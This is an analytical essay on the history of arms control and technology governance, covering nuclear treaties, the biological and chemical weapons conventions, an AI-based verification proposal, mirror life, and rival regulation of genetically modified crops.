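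American officials wanted a new treaty that would cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and include China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that two-sided limits had become obsolete because China's arsenal had grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, RFE/RL reported. China replied that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Parity is much harder to define for three countries than for two. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both can succeed only if China has no warheads. A deal would require some country to accept less than it wants, and the United States might, since it can deter two rivals without equalling their total.

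Both countries could add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the scope for this as follows:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, starting within days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons, fairly quickly |
| Submarines | 400–500 more warheads, over many months | 200–300 more |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, at considerable cost and delay | About 400 more |

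In 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening four missile tubes on each American submarine that the navy had closed to comply with New START. But Howard, in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (October 2026), still counted only 20 of the 24 tubes on each boat as operational. She warned that the next class of submarines would cut the fleet's tubes by 43 percent, from 336 to 192. Compared with the 280 tubes in use, the cut is 31 percent. The navy's building plans will therefore reduce the number of tubes even without a treaty.

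American nuclear strategy is changing too, though perhaps not towards a larger strategic force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to rely more on short-range weapons in regional wars and less on being able to destroy an enemy's long-range missiles. Giving up the aim of destroying those missiles would remove one reason to add American warheads for every Chinese silo, but it could also make the first use of a nuclear weapon more likely.

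On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the three countries had made much the same statement in 2022, with a stronger commitment to disarmament. The day after the summit Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, Sputnik reported.

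### A ban on weather weapons

The nuclear powers have agreed more easily on treaties limiting weapons that none of them much wants. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to try to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. They flew more than 2,600 missions, and it is still unclear how much extra rain fell. After the press exposed the programme, the Senate called for a ban, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical draft treaties.

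The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in 1977. Its members may not attack one another by manipulating nature, for example by causing earthquakes or changing the weather, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. The convention does not ban manipulation with smaller effects, or research. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

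No government has formally accused another of breaking the convention, but the superpowers gave up very little by agreeing to it. Neither had a weapon that could reliably cause a drought or an earthquake, and generals had little use for one whose effects might drift over their own troops. The ban could still matter if the technology improves, because governments can more easily refuse a weapon before their armies have trained with it. But an early ban may not last, as the Hague declaration on bombs from balloons had shown.

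### Did the large treaties change what the rivals built?

The INF Treaty is the clearest case of the nuclear powers agreeing to destroy weapons they were still deploying. Some of the American missiles were less than five years old. But Gorbachev had already decided that the SS-20 had made his country less safe, because it had led the United States to place missiles within minutes of Soviet targets. A leader who disagreed would probably not have signed.

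The effect of the ABM Treaty is harder to judge. In 1969 the Nixon administration had planned a dozen defensive sites, and the Soviet Union might have responded with many more missiles. But the Senate had approved the first sites by a single vote, and the interceptors of the time were easy to overwhelm or deceive. The treaty probably made an already doubtful project politically impossible. The 1972 freeze on launchers had less effect. Soviet silo construction had begun to slow before the signing, and the competition moved to warheads.

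The START treaties took effect after the Cold War, when Russia could not afford its old arsenal and the United States no longer saw a need for its own. Leaders could also make deep cuts without a treaty. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no inspections. Outsiders have never been able to confirm how fully Russia did so, and American officials now say these weapons put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage. The cuts to strategic weapons, which inspectors checked, have caused far less suspicion.

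New START also seems to have influenced later decisions. The Federation of American Scientists finds that both countries planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Those plans take decades to change, so the few months since the treaty expired in February 2026 are a poor test of how much the limits mattered. Bombers are the exception, because either country could arm them quickly.

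## Biological and chemical technology, 1969–2026

Biological weapons, like weather weapons, were easier for the United States to give up than nuclear ones. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would renounce them, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

The American programme had run since 1943, but few commanders wanted the weapons, which acted slowly, depended on the weather and could harm the troops who used them. Nuclear weapons also already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon had political reasons to act too, since nerve gas from an army test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and critics were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.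 He could make a concession to them by giving up the biological weapons and still keep most of the chemical ones. In public he said he hoped to set an example that would contribute to peace, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend. The convention provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms because it had already given up biological weapons and thought a country that cheated would gain little from them.

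### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders thought they could gain a good deal by cheating. In about 1973, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug industry but worked on weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Prominent biologists had told the leaders that the new genetics could produce better weapons. The biologists also needed the money, because Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had suppressed genetics for years. Some officials did not believe that the Americans had ended their own programme. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that the FBI had encouraged this suspicion by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

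In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the death toll at more than 100, but the most careful investigation, led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, documented at least 66 deaths. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980. Several Western scientists, including Meselson, found the meat story plausible, and nobody had the right to go and check. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

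Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites. Their hosts evaded questions, but the experts concluded that the programme was meant for attack. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

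Yeltsin ordered the programme closed that year, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s because Russia would not open its military laboratories. According to New Paradigms Forum, Vladimir Putin again denies that the Soviet programme existed, and Russia shows no sign of having dismantled it. Russia's secrecy is consistent with a surviving programme but does not prove that one exists.

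### Why Washington rejected inspectors

Iraq gave governments another reason to want inspections. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that it had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents.

Members of the convention had begun negotiating an inspection protocol that year. Under the 2001 draft, countries would declare their most relevant sites, accept some random visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no redrafting could make it acceptable.

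American officials argued that a state that cheated would not declare its secret laboratory, and that a visit to a declared one would prove little because vaccine makers and weapons makers use similar equipment. They also feared that inspections would expose trade secrets, an objection that *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) emphasises. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a single strain or process, and an inspector might learn enough to help a competitor.

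The government had secrets of its own. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American defence researchers had built a small production plant and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet to learn what an enemy could do. Washington considered the work defensive and therefore legal, but it would have protested if inspectors had found the same things in Russia.

Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible. Inspectors cannot audit living organisms as they audit plutonium, because a tiny sample can be grown into more. But the visits of 1991 and the discoveries in Iraq suggest that experts on site can recognise a large programme. A small one in a working drug laboratory would be much harder to find.

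### Inspectors in chemical plants

Armies had more use for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with them in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and in 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stockpiles.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making and storing chemical weapons, both of which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had allowed. The ban covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon. Three lists determine what members must declare and how closely inspectors check it. The first contains chemicals with almost no use outside weapons, the second those with some commercial uses, and the third those that industry makes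 in bulk.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| Reports on relevant sites | Annual forms, which many members do not send | Compulsory declarations |
| Routine inspections | None | About 240 a year at industrial plants before the pandemic |
| Inspections on suspicion | None, but members can complain to the Security Council | Any member can demand one |
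| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |

The staff in the last column belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors work under "managed access", which lets a company cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off computer screens, as long as it answers the inspectors' questions another way. The software that analyses samples can hide everything about a product except whether it contains a listed chemical.

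Chemical manufacturers helped to design these procedures and hosted trial inspections. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose exports if their countries stayed out of the treaty, which restricts trade in some listed chemicals with non-members. The American industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in this way, whereas drug companies faced no such loss if the biological protocol failed. The Senate approved the chemical treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

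Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, about 94 percent of it Russian or American. They were supposed to destroy everything by 2007, or 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Both were late because destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive, not because they wanted to keep them. Russia needed foreign money, and Americans who lived near the depots objected to incinerators. In 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its old stockpile, so much of the American reduction would probably have happened without the treaty.

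The treaty's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection, which a member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. The target cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The target gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it may have five days to remove evidence.

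No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and a search that found nothing would help to clear a guilty state. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria or Russia.

### Syria and Russia

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. President Obama threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention. By June 2014 foreign ships had taken away the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared.

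Syria had not declared everything. International investigators blamed its air force for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and for several attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria could keep for peaceful purposes. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the members of the convention, none of whom has a veto there, gave the OPCW its own power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for the rest. The OPCW estimated that they might have to check more than 100 sites. Still, Assad had lost 1,300 tonnes of material that he could have used in the war.

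Russia's violations involved much smaller amounts. Inspectors can account for a stockpile of 40,000 tonnes, but they cannot rule out a laboratory that makes enough poison to kill one person. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. He survived, but a local woman later died. In 2019 the convention's members added the Novichok agents to its first list, the first change to any of the lists. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Britain accused them of helping to develop Novichok and another chemical that it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia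 denies carrying out the poisonings.

### Inspection or usefulness?

Whether a government wanted the weapons predicts cheating better than whether it faced inspectors. The United States gave up biological weapons without inspections, and Syria kept chemical weapons while inspectors were in the country. The largest stockpiles belonged to two nuclear powers that no longer needed them.

Rival states can disagree about how useful a weapon is. In the early 1970s the US government thought biological weapons were nearly worthless, while the Soviet government was about to expand its programme. A treaty without inspectors is safe only if every important member thinks the weapon has little use, and continues to think so as the technology improves.

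Inspection mainly helped outsiders establish more quickly what had happened. It took thirteen years to settle the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Investigators assigned blame for Khan Shaykhun in less than seven months, partly because they could compare samples with what the OPCW knew about Syria's stockpile. Neither case led to a strong collective response, and Russia's protection delayed any punishment of Syria for cheating.

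CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the biological convention much of the credit for keeping these weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible, since the treaty made it shameful to admit having them, though most members had never wanted them. Paxton and Yassif's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* collects proposals for making the weapons less attractive to governments. Better vaccines and disease surveillance, for example, would reduce what an attacker could gain even if inspectors never found the laboratory.

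### An AI system to check a treaty without inspectors

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention took up verification again for the first time in two decades, creating a working group that had to decide by consensus. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the report.

By then the United States appeared to have changed its position. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

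No plan followed. On 15 December American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva, advertised in the flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) as a discussion of how AI could help with verification and enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench, whose author attended, noted that DiNanno mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI.

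AI could help analysts compare research papers, purchases and official declarations. But as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to. False alarms would also be a problem. If 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were hiding weapons work, a system that flagged 90 percent of the guilty laboratories and 2 percent of the innocent ones would flag four or five guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones. Only about one alarm in 45 would be right, and somebody would still have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which.

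Fluegel agrees that AI cannot solve the problem alone, but he saw Trump's speech as a chance to involve a government that had resisted verification since 2001. That chance had shrunk by August 2026, when American diplomats questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the working group's draft. Iran and Russia had also raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that members were still divided over export controls too. Some wanted easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse a sale.

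By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but agreement on any paragraph lapses if they cannot agree on the whole. They left themselves five days, from 7 to 11 December, to finish before a review conference in 2027. If adopted, the draft would create another working group to discuss what verification might involve, but it would not send out inspectors.

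### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments because nobody knew whether the new organisms might spread disease. The request had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have defied it.

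About 150 people, including several Soviet scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments, with stronger containment for riskier ones, and to keep the ban on the most dangerous. They left biological weapons off the agenda, though the Soviet Union was already building Biopreparat.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, who could lose their grants for violating them. Companies could follow them voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to everyone. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, arguing that the dangers had been exaggerated and that rigid rules would drive research abroad.

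They had some evidence for the second point. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required the highest level of containment under the guidelines. The team flew to Britain to use a military laboratory at Porton Down, but contamination ruined the experiment. A rival group working with Genentech, a young Californian company, built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines treated synthetic DNA more leniently, so the group could work in the United States, and it succeeded first.

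Congress never passed the bills, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979. By the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments or required only simple precautions. Competition added to the pressure to relax them, but the evidence on safety had also changed. Researchers had done a great many experiments without a known case of harm, and tests designed to look for danger had found less than researchers had feared. Rabitz expects international rules on a new technology to start weak and become stricter over time, but these domestic rules followed the opposite course.

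The rules did not make the United States lose its lead. Britain, Japan and other competitors adopted guidelines too, often modelled on the American ones, and in 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the United States was still ahead in commercial biotechnology. The timing also helped, since Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, dates the industry's commercial phase from 1980, and so few companies had products to lose during the strictest years. The Soviet Union did move ahead in biological weapons, because the United States had given them up and not because of the laboratory guidelines.

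The NIH guidelines still exist, while modified crops came under separate rules. The US government has since tightened control over experiments that could make germs more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump stopped federal funding for such work in China and Iran, and paused funding for it in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy.

### Mirror life

Fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, scientists returned to discuss mirror life, which does not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each kind. Mirror life would use the opposite hand. In December 2024, an international group that included a scientist from Tianjin University in China warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants (National Academies,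 *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

Governments had been funding research toward mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and its Chinese equivalent supported work on mirror versions of the machinery that reads genes, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Kate Adamala, one of the American researchers, gave up trying to build mirror cells and helped write the warning. Several American funders now refuse to support the creation of mirror life.

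At Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the organisers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that they might succeed in ten to 30 years.

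Restraint should be easier with mirror life than it was with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits. If the warnings are right, mirror bacteria would also endanger the country that made them. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. They also recommend working with China from the start, because an agreement among American allies alone might convince Beijing that there was something to compete for.

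The plan depends on governments believing the warnings. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that some might think they could control the organism or use it as a weapon, as Soviet leaders did with diseases that Washington had dismissed. Inspectors who arrived after the first success might be too late, so any useful rule has to cover some of the earlier steps. WHO names creating a complete mirror genome as one possible step. Chemists want smaller mirror molecules for medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists have not agreed where the work should stop between those molecules and a complete genome.

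## Genetically modified crops under rival rulebooks, 1986–2026

The American guidelines that followed Asilomar governed laboratories, but by the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant modified crops in open fields. A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, usually from another species. Most GM crops now on sale survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill them, make an insect-killing protein that normally comes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), or do both. Although GM crops gave no country a weapon, governments cared about them because a country with good seeds could gain a large export industry, and because some governments, above all China's, regard the food supply as a matter of national security.

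In June 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough to cover biotechnology. Its Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology assigned the Department of Agriculture to check whether a plant might become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate plants that made their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration to regulate food. Officials reasoned that a plant's risks depend on its traits, whatever method produced them. They also said they did not want to hold back an "infant industry" in which the United States led. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would treat most GM foods like other foods and invited companies to consult it voluntarily.

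The European Community chose to regulate the process used to make an organism. A directive of April 1990 required permission to release any genetically modified organism. Rapeseed that tolerates a weedkiller would need approval if a laboratory had inserted the gene, but not if breeders had produced the trait with older methods. A company applied through one country, and if others objected, national governments voted on the application.

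The contrast was never complete. The US Department of Agriculture regulated most early GM crops because of the process used to make them, in which developers inserted the new genes using DNA from a plant pest. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* (2026) places countries along a spectrum between the two approaches.

### Europe stops approving

The difference mattered little at first. In 1996 European governments allowed imports of weedkiller-tolerant soybeans from Monsanto, an American company, and in 1998 they approved its insect-resistant maize, MON 810, for planting. But in March 1996 the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first GM soybeans arrived that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones.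 Campaigners found that consumers no longer trusted food regulators, and supermarkets began to promise their own brands contained no GM ingredients.

The European Community stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the Community had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No law established the halt, and the Community later denied that there had been a halt.

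The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued in part that Europe's halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM trade and impede research.

In a September 2006 report, a WTO panel found that a general halt on approvals had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The halt had caused "undue delay", which trade rules forbid, in 24 of the 27 applications the panel examined. The panel also ruled against national bans on crops that the Community had already approved, because none of the bans was based on a proper risk assessment.

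The complainants had won on procedure. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's summary of the interim report, *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), the panel did not decide whether GM products were safe, whether Europe could require approval before sale, or whether GM and conventional crops were "like" products. The last question could have mattered most, since trade rules forbid governments from treating imports worse than like domestic products. If the panel had found GM and conventional maize to be like products, Europe would have had to defend its whole separate system for GM crops.

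In *European Communities*, a legal analysis of the case, Howse and Horn think the panel should have given more weight to scientific doubts about the original risk assessments. They concede this would have been difficult, because Europe's own regulators had judged the crops safe. They also point out that the panel left governments some freedom to regulate, since a measure with aims beyond health and environmental protection might be lawful under other trade agreements that require no scientific basis.

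### Why the ruling changed so little

Europe had already resumed approvals in May 2004, with a GM sweetcorn for import, after adopting the rules that the five governments had demanded. Those rules require a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient is GM, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Food companies avoided ingredients that would require a label, while farmers kept buying GM feed.

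The voting system then produced different results for imports and for planting. National governments rarely reached the weighted majority needed to approve or reject a crop, so the decision passed to the European Commission, which usually approved imports. The Commission moved slowly on planting, and governments found ways to refuse. In 2015 a new law let them ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without proving any risk. Seventeen of the 28 members, and regions of two others, opted out. MON 810 is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially.

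In January 2008 the United States asked the WTO for permission to raise tariffs in retaliation. It agreed with the European Union to suspend the arbitration a month later, and the US trade representative's office still lists the case as pending. Canada and Argentina settled in return for regular talks. Retaliation would have hurt European exporters, but it could not have made shoppers buy food labelled as genetically modified or persuaded governments to defy voters who disliked it.

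### A treaty for importers

While European approvals were frozen, governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, in January 2000. It took effect in September 2003. Before a company first ships a living modified organism for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, it must get the importing country's consent. The importer has 270 days to decide, may ask for more information, and may refuse even if the science is uncertain.

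The main exporters bargained hard over the protocol and then mostly stayed out. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay negotiated together as the Miami Group and secured lighter rules for grain that people or animals will eat, which made up far more of the trade than seed. Exporters of such grain must declare that a cargo may contain GM organisms, but the protocol itself does not require them to get consent in advance. The United States could not join because it had never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Canada and Argentina signed but did not ratify, and Australia did not sign. Brazil and India are the largest growers of GM crops that did join, and China joined too.

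The absence of those exporters weakened the protocol as a defence in trade disputes. Europe cited it in the WTO case, but the panel refused to take it into account because it did not bind every WTO member. Their absence mattered much less at the border, because a country can enforce its own rule against GM seed at its ports whether or not the exporter has signed the protocol. A reciprocal limit on warships, by contrast, would have been worthless without the United States or Japan.

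Zambia used that power in 2002, before the protocol took effect. During a food shortage that threatened more than two million Zambians, President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize that was partly GM. He said hunger did not justify giving people "poison". Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize only in milled form, so that farmers could not plant the kernels, but Zambia refused even that. The World Food Programme had to find other food, and the mass starvation that aid officials had feared did not follow.

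American officials blamed Europe for Zambia's refusal of GM maize as food aid. Zambia did worry that the maize would spread into local crops and that it would lose European customers, but this can explain only part of the decision. Milling would have removed most of the danger to local crops, Zambia sold little maize to Europe, and the European Commission said that accepting the aid would not endanger exports. Mwanawasa said he feared the maize would harm people's health, in a country where people eat maize at almost every meal. No European rule required Zambia to refuse, but European doubts about GM food probably made that fear more credible.

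### China's long preparation

China treated GM crops as strategic from the beginning. In 1986, the same year as the American framework, its high-technology plan made bioengineering a priority. According to the journalist Weinland, successive five-year plans from 1991 to 2005 supported GM research. Farmers began planting insect-resistant cotton in 1997, with seed from Monsanto and a public research institute. Chinese varieties later took most of the market. In 2008 the government announced a GM research programme worth about $3.5 billion.

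China kept foreign companies from gaining the same foothold in food crops. It banned foreign investment in breeding and producing GM crops and limited foreigners to minority stakes in conventional seed companies, according to testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Agricultural Biotechnology Policy in China*.

In 2009 China's agriculture ministry gave safety certificates to two kinds of insect-resistant rice and one GM corn, all from Chinese researchers. Farmers still could not legally plant them, because a variety also needs a separate registration before anyone can sell the seed, and these three never received it. Scientific American reported in 2014 that the certificates had expired and the crops were still not being grown, and attributed this to strong public opposition. Some opponents feared unknown effects on health. Others claimed that GM food, which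 the government wanted for national strength, was an American plot to harm the Chinese.

Xi Jinping set out his position on genetically modified crops in a December 2013 speech on rural policy, which the Party published the following autumn. Dim Sums' *Xi Jinping endorses GMO technology* (2014) paraphrases him as saying that China should be bold in research and careful in commercialisation. Xi wanted the country to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology, and ISAAA's *Book Captures Chinese President's Views on GM* quotes him as saying that foreign companies must not occupy the market.

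The instruction allowed China to pursue ambitious research while remaining cautious about planting. The delay in planting frustrated Chinese scientists, but it also kept Monsanto out until Chinese companies were ready. Protecting the home industry cannot fully explain the delay, because the rice that never reached the market was Chinese and had no important foreign competitor. Fear of a public backlash better explains why the rice was held back.

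### The corn that China turned away

China was meanwhile importing so much GM grain that its regulators had influence over American farms. In 2010 Syngenta, a Swiss company, began selling corn with an insect-resistance trait called MIR 162 in the United States, where regulators had approved it, although China had not. Chinese inspectors began finding traces of the trait in American cargoes in November 2013. They rejected at least 1.25 million tonnes of corn, according to AgroPages' *China's GM research to be strengthened*, before China approved the trait in December 2014.

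Only a few percent of American corn carried MIR 162, but grain from many farms ends up in the same silo. Suppose that 3 percent of farms grow an unapproved variety and that a silo takes grain from 100 farms. The chance that the silo contains none of that variety is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5 percent. An exporter who wants to guarantee a clean cargo therefore has to keep grain separate from the field onward, or persuade every farmer not to plant the variety until the importer approves it.

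China may have had commercial motives too. It had just harvested a record corn crop, and imported corn was cheaper than its own, so traders suspected that the inspections were also meant to protect Chinese farmers. American farmers sued Syngenta for selling the seed too early, and in 2017 the company agreed to settle for $1.51 billion.

By then Syngenta belonged to ChemChina, a Chinese state-owned chemical company, which had completed its purchase that June for $43 billion, the largest foreign takeover by a Chinese company. A Chinese state-owned company thus paid American farmers over losses that followed from a Chinese import rule. The purchase gave China patents, laboratories and a worldwide sales network that it had not managed to build itself. China's own rules prevented foreign companies from making a similar purchase there. GRAIN, which campaigns against corporate control of farming,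 now counts Sinochem-Syngenta, the result of a later merger, among the giant state-owned companies at the centre of China's seed programme.

### Planting at last

Large trials of GM crops in China covered about 267,000 hectares in 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *6 things to know about China's GM food development*. That December, the agriculture ministry completed its first registrations of GM corn and soybean varieties for sale. A second list in October 2024 brought the totals to 64 corn and 17 soybean varieties, according to USDA's *New Genetically Modified Corn and Soybean Variety Registration List Published* (2025). The first two lists included a sentence tying the planted area to a national plan, which does not appear in the third list, published in 2025.

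The Chinese government still controlled seed sales and planting, which left companies with a glut of seed, according to *China ramps up GM corn planting* (Chu and Cao, 2025). Analysts and executives expected GM corn to rise from about 0.7 million hectares in 2024 to around 3 million in 2025, which would still be only 7 percent of China's corn. Adoption was faster in the United States, where GM soybeans reached 17 percent of the soybean area in 1997, their second year on sale, and about 68 percent by 2001, according to *How Will China’s Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* (Agricultural Policy Review).

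Poor yields are one reason for China's slower start. Three people in the industry told Chu and Cao that yields had fallen by 10 to 20 percent in some trial regions in 2022 and 2023, though the government has not published the trial results. The three sources blamed seeds that did not suit local conditions or that companies had rushed to market. The insect-resistance gene may work well in a variety that is otherwise worse than the one it replaces, so a country that hurries to catch up can lose through poor breeding what it gains from the gene.

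Growing more GM corn could reduce China's need for imports, but the country still buys more than 100 million tonnes of corn and soybeans a year, mostly GM. While China kept most GM food crops out of its own fields, its purchases paid for a good part of their expansion abroad. About 60 percent of Brazil's soybeans go to China, according to Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GM crops, and Brazil accounted for 91 percent of the worldwide growth in GM area between 2018 and 2024.

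### Did Europe pay a strategic price?

Four countries, all in the Americas, grow most of the world's GM crops. The figures below come from Plantae and from AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025).

| | GM crops in 2024, million hectares | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 | 36% |
| Brazil | 67.9 | 32% |
| Argentina | 23.8 | 11% |
| Canada | 11.7 | 6% |
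| All other countries | 31.0 | 15% |

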